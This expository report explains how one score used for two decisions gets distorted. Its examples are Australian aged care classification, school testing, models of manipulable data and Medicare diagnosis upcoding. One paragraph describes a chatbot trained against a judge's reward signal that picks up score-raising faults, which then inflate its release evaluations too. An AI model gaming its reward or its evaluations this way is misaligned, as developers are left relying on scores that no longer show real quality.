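# Measurements that serve two purposes and the distortions that follow

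## How one score comes to drive two decisions

A dual-purpose measurement is a single score used for two decisions, at least one of which matters to someone who can influence the score. Care homes, hospitals and schools use such scores, armies have used them in wartime, and companies that train artificial intelligence now use them too. In all these settings, pressure on the score from one decision also affects the other. For example, if a care home has a financial reason to raise its score, that pressure also affects staffing plans based on the score.

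When a woman moves permanently into an Australian care home, an assessor from outside the home examines her and sends the results to the federal health department, which assigns her a class, according to the data definitions of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). The Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC) has thirteen classes for permanent residents, including one for people who enter for planned palliative care. Her class determines the variable part of the subsidy that the home receives for her, as the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains in *How residential aged care funding assessments work*. According to Estia Health (2023), a company that runs care homes, each class has a funding rate, a minimum target for minutes of care from all care staff, and a separate target for minutes from registered nurses. Homes plan their rosters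 around these targets, as Estia Health (2026) tells families who are choosing a home, so the same assessment helps determine both the home's income and its staffing.

The score measures acuity, which is how much care a person needs. The assessor is the person, organisation or computer model that produces the score. In Australia, the visiting examiner and the department share that role, and the score is the resident's class. The class has a payment use, which is setting the home's income, and an allocation use, which is setting care minutes. The term "allocation use" also covers any other decision about who gets staff, care or other resources. A home's case mix is the average acuity of all its residents.

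The home does not do the assessing, but it has an interest in the result and some influence over it. The department's *Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC) Funding Guide* (2025) includes a procedure for requesting reclassification, and Estia Health wrote in 2023 that homes that document needs accurately and manage reassessments well are best placed to get sufficient funding. This is proper, but a home could put the same effort into making residents look sicker than they are, which people in healthcare call upcoding. In economists' formal models, the score becomes less informative when the stakes are higher, meaning that the assessed party gains more from a higher score.

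### Why organisations reuse a score

The most obvious reason to use one score for two decisions is that a second measurement costs money. At 30 June 2023 some 184,000 permanent residents had a current AN-ACC assessment, according to GEN Aged Care Data's official fact sheet *People's care needs in aged care*. A separate assessment for staffing would have meant examining all of them again. Designing a new measure also costs money, and people tend to misjudge how much. In the 1990s seventeen American states and six city school districts joined the New Standards Project, which tried to build richer tests in which pupils performed tasks. One of its difficulties, according to Ho and Polikoff (2025) in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, was that it apparently underestimated the time and money such tests need before they can support decisions about schools on a large scale.

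Two scores can also disagree, and then officials have to explain why. From 2011 the US government let states out of parts of No Child Left Behind, the 2001 law that held schools to account for test results. Some states then graded schools from A to F by one method and picked schools for intervention by another. Ho and Polikoff report that researchers worried this would cause needless confusion. A school could, for example, hold a respectable grade and still be picked for intervention. Using a single score removes the need to explain, but it does so by hiding the disagreement, and two methods that rank schools differently may both be measuring something real.

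Funding records also cover nearly everyone, because a provider that needs an assessment to get paid will make sure it happens. Australia's previous funding instrument covered over 97% of people in permanent residential care in June 2020, according to AIHW's *Residential aged care*, which uses those data to describe residents with dementia. Few voluntary surveys come near that figure. Education researchers like state test scores for a similar reason, because they allow comparisons across school systems and over time.

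Reuse is sometimes planned from the start. Kathy Eagar and colleagues designed the AN-ACC for funding care, and also recommended it to the public as a fair way to compare the quality of care between facilities (Medical Xpress, 2020). At other times, officials reuse a score because nothing better exists. When American states began to rate teachers by their students' progress, most teachers taught subjects or years without a suitable state test. Ho and Polikoff mention an art teacher whose rating depended partly on students' improvement in mathematics.

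### Validity belongs to a use

A mathematics test may be excellent and still be the wrong basis for rating an art teacher. Specialists in educational measurement hold that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores and a particular purpose. The American professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for proposed uses. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends that definition and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as one idea, so research on a test has to ask whether the test is adequate for the specific purpose. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that it can decide who moves up a year, let alone rate their teachers. Anyone who proposes a new use has to provide new evidence for it.

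Some theorists object that this definition combines two separate questions, what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. They would use "validity" for the meaning and "justification" for the use. On either account, someone who uses a score from one decision to make another still has to show that it suits the second.

Suppose a funding class correctly groups care home residents by what their care costs. One resident in the class needs two carers to lift her, three times a day. Another walks well but has dementia and needs somebody nearby through the evening. Their care may cost the same, so a subsidy that treats them alike would be fair to the home, but a roster that did so could fail them both, even though nobody has cheated. To justify using the class to allocate staff, the department would need evidence that residents in it need similar amounts and kinds of staff time. A study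 of costs would provide only part of that evidence.

Attaching stakes to a test creates a second gap. Ho and Polikoff, following earlier work by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton, argue that evidence gathered when little depends on a test is inadequate to support its use for accountability, because people behave differently once something depends on the result. Schools may drill pupils on the kinds of question they expect, or move teaching time away from subjects that the state does not test. A validation study done before the stakes were attached therefore describes conditions that no longer hold. Ho and Polikoff also object to a common division of labour, in which a test's developer gathers evidence of what the scores show about each student and leaves later users to justify using them for accountability. They want developers to anticipate that second use, since experience suggests it will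 follow.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure when people start to base decisions on it. The first comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist who was then advising the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that around 1970 he and his colleagues had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, national income and interest rates. The Bank preferred a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing deposits, and it used the stability of the relationship as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for that measure, though it held for a narrower one. Similar relationships were becoming unreliable in most developed countries, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the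 central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart stated this observation as a law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the law in 1997 in its more familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart called the law a "jocular footnote", and when he repeated it in 1997 he left out the words "tend to", although the more cautious original fits his evidence better.

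In his explanation of the British case, banks changed what the broad measure meant by pursuing ordinary business under new rules, without any deceit. Once the controls had gone, they competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, so deposits grew, and the broad measure grew with them. Some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing the money they borrowed. His critics blamed the growth on lax monetary policy instead.

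Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, studied how to evaluate social programmes. His law is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator will come under "corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. The clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves, shows both effects. Officers under pressure to raise it could fail to record complaints, which makes the number less accurate. They could also reward a burglar caught in the act for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which can harm justice as well as the statistics. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that the more burglaries a burglar confessed to, the lighter the sentence could be, and he believed that some of these confessions were false.

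Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons is still telling. People in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

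Both laws hold for a number with a single use. A second use brings in people who rely on the number but have no part in gaming it. Campbell's account of the Vietnam War contains an example, although he did not single it out for this reason. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, so the US military began to count only the bodies left on the battlefield, a figure meant to be conservative and verifiable. It used the count to follow the course of the war and also to judge individual battalions, which put field commanders under pressure to produce bodies. Analysts following the war read totals built from those same reports, though they had not asked any battalion for a higher figure.

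Such bystanders also can't easily correct the number. Suppose a home overstates the needs of one resident in five. A payer who suspects this can cut the rate for every class until the total bill is about right. That doesn't help a nurse who allocates staff time by class, because she needs to know which residents' needs are overstated.

### Three patterns of incentive

The severity of the distortion depends partly on what each use rewards. Sometimes both reward a higher score. By 2017, for example, thirty American states had adopted at least one end-of-course exam for high school students. These exams commonly count both for the student, who may need to pass, and toward the school's rating. Student and school both benefit from a generous score, so neither has a motive to hold it down.

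Training an AI system can produce the same pattern. Developers train a chatbot partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and the person or second AI model that assigns it is called the judge. If the developer also relies on the same sort of score when deciding whether to release the chatbot, as OpenAI did in part with a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, then a fault that raised scores in training will probably raise them again in the test. The chatbot needs no motive for this to happen, because the adjustment favours whatever scores well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general hazard as a metric that helps to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful.

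In other arrangements, one use rewards a higher score and the other penalizes it. A higher AN-ACC class brings the home more subsidy but also requires more minutes of care, which the home must pay staff to provide. Schools face a similar conflict when officials judge them on growth, because a high result this spring counts as an achievement but also raises the baseline for next year. Ho and Polikoff warn that some growth models create an incentive to artificially deflate earlier scores.

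Opposed incentives might cancel out and leave an accurate number if they were about equal in size and fell on the same party at the same time. But if the subsidy for a class exceeds the cost of supplying its minutes, the home still gains by overstating, and if the subsidy is less than that cost, the home gains by understating. A home that can collect the subsidy without supplying the minutes has only the incentive to overstate.

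In the remaining pattern, only one side has a stake in the score. The GEN fact sheet reports that 95% of the residents with a current assessment had some mobility needs. A statistician who uses that figure wants it to be accurate and gains nothing from a higher or lower one, so the statistician's use does nothing to counter a home's interest in a higher class. If the recorded needs of residents rise over several years, the residents may have become frailer, or homes may have become more thorough in recording frailty and asking for reassessment, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The statistician also does not choose the instrument. In October 2022 the government replaced the old funding tool with the AN-ACC to match payments better to needs and costs, so anyone following residents' needs across that date has to use two different measures.

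## Why higher stakes make a score less informative

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how a score comes to reflect both real differences and skill at raising the score, and why it becomes less informative about those differences as more depends on it. Its examples include a bank that sets interest rates from credit scores while borrowers open and close accounts to improve theirs, and a search engine that ranks websites while their owners rewrite pages to rank higher. The same model applies to a care home and the government that pays it.

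### Need and gaming in one number

In the model, each home has two characteristics that the payer can't see. One is η (the Greek letter eta), the score the home would get if nothing depended on it. Frankel and Kartik call this the natural action, and for a care home it would be close to the residents' true acuity. The other is γ (gamma), or gaming ability, which is how far the home raises its score for a given reward. A high γ may come from skill with paperwork, a pressing need for money or a willingness to cheat. The payer sees only the score, x:

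x = η + mβγ

Here β (beta) is how strongly the decision responds to the score. With β = 1, a home that scores one point higher gets one more unit of subsidy, and with β = 0 the score doesn't affect the subsidy. The letter m is how easily homes can manipulate the score. It can also represent the stakes, because a home that cares twice as much about the money exaggerates as much as one that finds exaggerating half as hard.

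The formula follows from the home weighing the gain from exaggerating against the cost. Each extra point on the score brings in β. The first bit of exaggeration takes little work, perhaps a generous reading of a borderline case, but each further bit takes more work and carries more risk. In the model the total cost is (x − η)²/(2mγ), so the cost of going slightly further is (x − η)/(mγ) per point. The home keeps exaggerating until that equals β, which happens when it has added mβγ to its natural score.

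Suppose m = 1 and every quantity is a difference from the average home. Home A's residents have needs 2 points above average, and its gaming ability is average. Home B's residents have needs only 0.8 points above average, but its gaming ability is 1.2 points above average. When nothing depends on the score, Home A scores 2 and Home B scores 0.8. At β = 0.5, they score 2 and 1.4. At β = 1, both score 2, so the payer cannot tell them apart. If β rises further, Home B scores higher than Home A.

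The same thing happens across a population of homes. Let η and γ be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep m = 1. The variance of the scores is then 1 + β², of which need contributes 1 and gaming contributes β². Need therefore accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in scores, which is 1 when β = 0, 0.8 when β = 0.5, and 0.5 when β = 1. As the stakes rise, a high score becomes weaker evidence of need and stronger evidence of gaming.

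### Why it helps to underuse a score

A payer in this position has to decide how much weight to give the scores. Frankel and Kartik assume that it wants each home's subsidy to match η, and they define its loss as the average squared difference between the two. In the example, a payer that ignored the scores and treated every home as average would have a loss of 1.

A naive payer studies the scores from a time when nothing depended on them. In those data x equals η exactly, so the payer sets β = 1 and pays each home according to its score. The homes then game their scores, and every subsidy is wrong by the amount of the home's gaming. The loss is 1, which is no better than if the payer had ignored the scores.

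A more careful payer collects new data and estimates the relationship again. The scores produced under β = 1 justify a weight of only 0.5, so the payer adopts that weight. Homes then game less, and the next round of data justifies 0.8, and the round after that 0.61. The swings get smaller until the payer reaches a weight that the resulting data support, at β ≈ 0.68. This is the self-consistent rule, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point, and its loss is about 0.32.

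The payer can do slightly better by announcing a lower weight in advance and keeping to it regardless of later data. The best such weight is about 0.59, which gives a loss of about 0.29.

To explain why, Frankel and Kartik divide the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the payer made the best possible use of the scores. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using them in some other way. The two parts in the example are as follows.

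| Rule | β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Self-consistent | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best committed | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero at the self-consistent weight, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost none. The same change gives homes less reason to game, which makes the scores noticeably more accurate. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 removes about 0.06 of information loss and adds only 0.03 of misallocation loss. Below 0.59, each further cut adds more misallocation loss than the information loss it removes.

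The committed rule is hard to keep, though. Once homes have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, their scores are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and any analyst who reviews the scheme will probably recommend raising it. If the payer agrees, homes game more and the advantage disappears. Competition also makes commitment hard. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't, so Frankel and Kartik expect a market with many lenders to end up at the self-consistent rule. A government that runs a subsidy scheme has no such competitors, so it can commit more easily.

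The reduction in loss in this example is modest, about a tenth, and far smaller than the reduction from noticing that homes game at all. It can be much larger when those who game the most also have the lowest natural scores. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, because a seller willing to buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In the most extreme version of their model, the self-consistent rule is almost useless and the committed rule is almost perfect.

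The right weight also depends on how easy the score is to manipulate. When need and gaming are uncorrelated, both the self-consistent weight and the best committed weight fall towards zero as manipulation gets easier, but the committed weight never drops below about 79% of the self-consistent one. If a decision uses several measurements, Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on those that people can easily change. For example, a lender might rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on the share of available credit used this month.

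### What a second user does to the first

So far, the same payer has both created the incentive and used the score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a related model in which the person being scored cares about an observer's opinion. When the stakes are higher, the score again reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. The most important result for a dual-purpose measurement is that showing the score to additional observers can make it less informative for the people who already use it.

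To see the size of this effect, suppose that a charity in the worked example starts to award grants to homes based on the same acuity scores, and that homes value the grants as much as the subsidy. Homes now respond to the sum of the two weights. If the payer and the charity each keep re-estimating until their own rule is self-consistent, each settles on a weight of 0.5. The combined weight is 1, so only half the variation in scores reflects need. The payer's loss rises from 0.32 to 0.5, even though it has reduced its own weight on the score from 0.68 to 0.5. The charity's arrival has the same effect on the scores as doubling m.

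The payer and the charity could agree to underuse the score. Their best option is a weight of about 0.42 each, which gives each a loss of about 0.46. That is slightly better than 0.5 but much worse than the 0.29 that a single committed payer could reach.

When scores are used to allocate resources, the second user may be a bystander, like the analysts who relied on the Vietnam body counts. Suppose a planner uses the scores to decide where to send a team of visiting physiotherapists, and the homes don't care where the team goes. Trusting the scores less limits her mistakes but doesn't make the scores more accurate, because the homes aren't responding to her.

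The payer can make the score more informative by giving it less weight. If it lowers the weight from 0.68 to 0.59, its own loss falls by about 0.03. The planner's loss falls by about 0.06, because she gets better information and can still use it as she thinks best. A payer that cares only about its own errors will therefore cut the weight less than she would like. If its errors and hers count equally, the best weight for the payment falls to about 0.47, even though the subsidies become slightly less accurate than under the self-consistent rule.

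Attaching new consequences to a score causes the harm, so a reader who changes nothing for the home does none. But homes may not know who is reading their scores or what will follow, and a published score can gain new users without anyone planning it. Limiting who sees a score can therefore protect it, which is part of the case for keeping some AI benchmarks private.

### When a higher score also brings duties

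In Frankel and Kartik's model, homes always want a higher score, but Australian homes must also provide the extra minutes of care that a higher score requires. The following example is this report's own, with invented dollar figures.

Suppose that moving a resident up one class brings the home an extra payment (p) of $40 a day, and that the additional care costs (c) $30. The net incentive, p − c, is $10, so the home gains by over-reporting. If the home has to hire agency nurses and the same care costs $55, the net incentive is −$15 and the home gains by under-reporting. When p and c are equal, the home gains nothing by misreporting in either direction.

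In the model, p − c replaces β. The variation that gaming adds to the scores depends on (p − c)², so a net penalty adds as much variation as a net reward of the same size. A payer who wants accurate scores might therefore try to set p equal to c.

But c differs between homes. A home that already has more staff than the minimum can move a resident up a class without hiring anyone, so its c is close to zero. A home that can't find nurses has a very high c. A payment that matches the average cost would therefore give well-staffed homes a reason to overstate residents' needs and short-staffed homes a reason to understate them. These errors could cancel out in the national average, so an official who checked only that average would miss them. The residents whose needs went unrecorded would mostly live in homes with too few nurses.

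### Distorted work as well as distorted scores

Gaming in these models uses some of the home's resources and changes its score, but not how it looks after its residents. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had studied how rewards affect the work itself. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

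Both models support weaker incentives. Holmström and Milgrom's employer weakens them so that unmeasured work still gets done, and Frankel and Kartik's payer weakens them so that the score stays accurate. These two reasons correspond roughly to the two halves of Campbell's law, the corrupted process and the corrupted indicator. A care home can have both problems at once, because a nurse who spends the afternoon building a case for reclassification is away from the residents and may also produce a misleading score.

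The remedies differ too. In Frankel and Kartik's model, an auditor who could remove every exaggeration would solve the payer's problem. The teacher in the multitask model may have taught exactly what the test measures and reported every result honestly, so an auditor would find no scores to correct.

### When higher stakes do less harm

The information loss in Frankel and Kartik's main model comes entirely from differences in gaming. If every home added the same amount to its score, the payer could subtract that amount and recover η exactly. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, makes such a uniform deduction from its payments to private insurers. But a payer that does this still overpays homes that game more than average and underpays the rest, including those that report honestly.

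Subtraction can also fail when everyone is equally able to game, if the scale has a top. Frankel and Kartik show this in an appendix with a score that takes only two values. Suppose that half of all residents have high needs, that the ideal subsidy is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, and that falsely claiming high needs costs a home 0.3. If the payer offers 1 and 0, every home claims high needs for every resident. Homes whose residents do have high needs can't claim a higher score, so the scores no longer distinguish anyone. The payer can accept this and pay 0.5 for everybody, with a loss of 0.25, or it can commit to paying 0.65 for a high score and 0.35 for a low one. A false claim then gains a home no more than it costs, so homes report honestly and the loss falls to about 0.12. Real classifications also have a top class, but crowding at the top should be less severe with thirteen classes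 than with two.

A more serious objection is that some responses to stakes are worth having. In slides also titled *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that if effort to raise a score is productive, the decision-maker should give the score more weight than accuracy alone would justify. If the decision-maker mainly wants to know about γ, the advice to underuse the score reverses. For instance, a university may want students who can work out what an exam requires and prepare for it.

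In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) tested this with Brazil's ENEM exam. The education ministry created the exam in 1998 to inform the public about high school performance, and redesigned it in 2009 so that universities could also use it for admissions. The selective federal universities then adopted it at different times, so some students took it when it mattered little to them personally, while others took it to compete for places at the best universities in their state. The researchers followed students who would probably have taken the exam anyway, and compared changes in states where universities had adopted it with changes in states where they hadn't yet.

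When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%. Private schools that built their teaching around test preparation saw especially large gains, as we would expect if schools were gaming the test. Yet the scores also became better predictors of university performance. Their correlations with staying enrolled and graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the outcome. This held even among students on the same degree programmes, so admission to better courses can't fully explain the increase. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were still early in their careers.

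Reyes and colleagues found that private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, with larger gains on the skills that best predicted success at university. So much of the preparation seems to have taught students things they later needed. It also widened inequality, because richer families could more easily pay for it.

This is good evidence against treating every response to stakes as noise, but it applies less well to acuity, because exaggerating a resident's needs doesn't change her condition the way studying can improve a student's mathematics. The nearest equivalent in a care home is a more careful examination that finds an unrecorded need, such as trouble swallowing. That would make the score more accurate, so a payment that encouraged it would do some good. Independent repeat examinations could show how much of a rise in scores came from finding such needs.

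The ENEM was used both to select university students and to compare schools, and university outcomes are evidence only about the first use. The preparation made the exam more useful to admissions officers, who want to know which applicants will succeed. Using average scores to compare the teaching in different schools is harder. Many Brazilian students also pay for preparation courses outside school, so part of a school's higher average may reflect those courses rather than its teaching.

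## How diagnoses are inflated when they set payment

Doctors record diagnoses partly so that whoever treats the patient next knows what is wrong. In the United States, the same entries often help determine what Medicare pays, and this has changed what doctors, hospitals and insurers write down. Some of the extra diagnoses are accurate, though not all of those lead to treatment, and others are false. They all raise payment in the same way, so it is much easier to show that records have changed than why.

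### From a clinical note to a payment

When a patient leaves hospital, a coder reads the notes and assigns each condition a code from a standard list. Software then places the stay in a payment group (a diagnosis-related group, or DRG). The main diagnosis and any operation determine the family of groups, and secondary diagnoses often determine the group within that family. Medicare calculates the payment by multiplying the group's weight by a base rate for the hospital. If a patient has bowel surgery and the coder adds anaemia from blood loss, that one code can move the stay into a better-paid group.

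Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare in which private insurers provide the cover. In 2025 it enrolled 55% of eligible people, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and pays more for members with higher risk scores. The insurer sends each member's diagnosis codes to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. To calculate the risk score, CMS sorts the codes into condition categories, gives each category a weight, and adds these weights to a weight for the member's age and sex.

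*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, applies the 2026 weights to an imaginary patient. Mr Smith is 73 and was treated last year for type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average member.

| | Coded as in traditional Medicare | With one more diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
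| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra weight for having both | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Sum of weights | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Final risk score | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

KFF prints the heart failure weight as 0.336, but its total of 1.034 requires 0.360. CMS calculates the final score by dividing the sum by 1.067, which keeps the average score at 1 from year to year, and then reducing the result by 5.9% because insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. The added diagnosis raises the payment by $1,968, or 18%. In KFF's example, the insurer finds it by rereading Mr Smith's medical records, so his care could be identical in both columns.

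### Fuller records, untreated illness and false entries

Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly for the procedures they perform, so they have little reason to list every condition a patient has. A Medicare Advantage insurer that lists them all, including conditions such as obesity, may therefore have the more accurate record. But the insurer will still receive too much money, because CMS calculates the payment weight for each condition from traditional Medicare's less complete records.

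Suppose 20 out of 100 people in traditional Medicare have a condition that adds $5,000 a year to the cost of their care, but doctors record it for only 10 of them. The extra $50,000 spent on the other 10 raises the average cost of the 90 people without a recorded diagnosis by about $556. The formula therefore adds $556 to everyone's basic payment and only $4,444 more for each recorded diagnosis. These additions total $100,000, which matches the actual extra cost as long as half the cases go unrecorded. An insurer with 100 identical members that truthfully records all 20 cases would receive about $144,000.

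Insurers also look for illness that nobody goes on to treat. One method is the health risk assessment, a questionnaire and check-up that a clinician carries out at a yearly wellness visit or in the member's home. In 2022 clinicians used these assessments to identify 17.1 million conditions that raise payments, and MedPAC found no other sign of treatment that year for a third of them. Those untreated conditions brought insurers $15 billion in 2023. Chart reviews, in which staff search medical records for diagnoses missing from doctors' claims, brought in $24 billion the same year for conditions that appeared in no other record of a visit. MedPAC puts the combined total at about $34 billion, less than the sum of the separate figures. Some insurers and their contractors use AI to pick the charts most likely to yield revenue.

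Looking for an undiagnosed illness can be good medicine. MedPAC thinks insurers should keep using health risk assessments to plan care but should not be paid more for a condition that nobody treats during the year. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews to find missing codes but not to check the codes they had already submitted. Such reviews would raise risk scores even if every reviewer were honest, because they would correct only omissions.

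Upcoding, in the strict sense, means making false entries, such as listing a condition the patient has recovered from, adding a diagnosis with no supporting evidence in the chart, or recording a milder illness as a severe one. Coding intensity covers accurate entries as well as false ones, because it measures only how many payment-raising diagnoses are recorded for comparable patients.

Claims data rarely show whether a code records a real but mild illness or an invented one, because both can appear as a diagnosis with no treatment after it. Insurers have pointed to mothers who were diagnosed with anaemia after childbirth but had no blood transfusion. HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, published a reply that doctors often manage such anaemia with iron or observation. An auditor can compare the code with the patient's chart, but staff who gain from the code may have written the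 chart.

Researchers can better judge whether diagnoses are inflated when they have a measure of illness that doesn't affect payment. MedPAC describes a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues on family doctors who joined corporate practices, many of which share in insurers' revenue. The risk scores of these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. Neither the patients' use of care nor a risk score based on their prescriptions rose with them. The patients are therefore unlikely to have become much sicker, although some of the new diagnoses could still have been correct.

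### What happened when the prices changed

Economists have often avoided having to judge individual codes by studying what happens when a code's value changes but patients' health does not. Leemore Dafny did this for American hospitals in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005). Many DRGs come in pairs, one for patients with complications and a lower-paid one for patients without. Until 1988, patients aged 70 or over went into the better-paid group automatically. Medicare then abolished the age rule and recalculated the weights, which produced large price changes for 43% of its admissions. In some pairs, recording a complication now raised the payment by much more than before.

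Hospitals responded to the higher prices mainly by changing how they coded patients, moving them into the diagnosis groups whose prices had risen most. For-profit hospitals did this the most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients or gave them more intensive or better care.

In *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied pneumonia and other respiratory infections, which coders can place in several groups. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points in those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points in those that converted to for-profit ownership. Non-profit hospitals also upcoded more in areas where for-profit hospitals were common. Differences in patients' health would have to be very large to explain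 these gaps. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of variation in gaming ability makes a measure less informative.

German data on premature babies come closer to isolating false entries. Since 2003, hospitals' payments for these babies have depended partly on birth weight, with sharp jumps at eight thresholds. True birth weights should be spread smoothly around a threshold such as 1,500 grams, so a surplus of babies recorded just below it, where payment is higher, points to misreporting. Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, estimated that hospitals had recorded at least 12,000 babies in too low a weight class and gained more than €100 million. They found more misreporting at thresholds with larger jumps in payment, and in hospitals that treated the babies after birth and so received the money.

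Among babies of similar weight, staff were more likely to understate the weight of those who would probably need expensive treatment, and less likely to do so for those with a poor chance of survival. The false weights therefore contained some information about the cost of treatment, but they are of little use to researchers who need actual birth weights.

Comparing private insurers with traditional Medicare is hard because people choose between them and may differ in health. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton instead looked at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county. This average rose as private plans gained members, which wouldn't happen if people moved from traditional Medicare and kept the same diagnoses. Geruso and Layton estimated that private plan members' scores were 6 to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare. The excess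 grew after a member joined and was larger where insurers and doctors' practices had closer business ties.

### How much extra Medicare pays private plans

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026. That is 14%, or $76 billion, more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of the extra $76 billion has a cause other than upcoding, though critics sometimes attribute all of it to upcoding.

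About $57 billion comes from favourable selection, meaning that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. For example, of two people with the same diagnoses, the one who goes to the doctor less often may be more likely to choose a private plan. The insurer gains even if every code is correct. Another $22 billion comes from coding intensity, which includes both accurate and false diagnoses. Without either effect, private plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

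MedPAC estimates coding intensity by comparing the average risk scores of people in private plans and traditional Medicare who are alike in age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution. It assumes that the two groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any difference in their scores to coding. For 2026, it projects that private plans' scores will be 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and still about 4% higher after CMS cuts them by 5.9%.

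In January 2026, CMS officials published a much lower estimate. They recalculated scores from 2022 data with CMS's new risk model, Version 28 (V28), which drops or limits many of the diagnoses that insurers recorded unusually often. After the 5.9% cut, they found only 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points of coding intensity remained. The Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, used this result to attack MedPAC. Buck (2026) wrote in a March 2026 memo, *MedPAC*, that coding intensity was "in reality much smaller" than MedPAC had estimated, at 1.5 to 2% instead of 10%.

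These two figures measure different things. The 10% is an estimate of what happened in 2022 under the old risk model, which CMS was still using. The officials calculated what would have happened that year if V28 had already been in force. Both CMS and MedPAC put the remaining excess under the old model at 10%, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026).

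The better comparison is between the officials' 1.5 to 2% and MedPAC's 4% for 2026, since both assume that V28 is fully in force. KFF attributes the difference to growth in coding between 2022 and 2026. Four years of growth at 0.7 points a year, the rate MedPAC uses for its projections, would raise the officials' estimate to between 4.3 and 4.8%, which agrees fairly well with MedPAC's. The officials' method also assumed that insurers wouldn't change their behaviour in response to V28. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, conclude that the method probably overstates how much V28 will achieve.

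The insurers' association AHIP also argued, in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025), that CMS had rejected MedPAC's figures, citing the agency's decision to keep its cut at 5.9%, the legal minimum. But CMS has never gone above the minimum since the law set one, so its decision in 2025 is little evidence that it rejected the figures.

A fairer complaint is that MedPAC's estimates change a lot. Buck cites an industry report that found a change of method had nearly quadrupled the estimated overpayment for 2024. MedPAC has also reduced its estimate for 2025 from 20% to 17% above traditional Medicare, mostly because newer data showed less coding intensity. Its projection for 2026 relies on a single year of data under V28.

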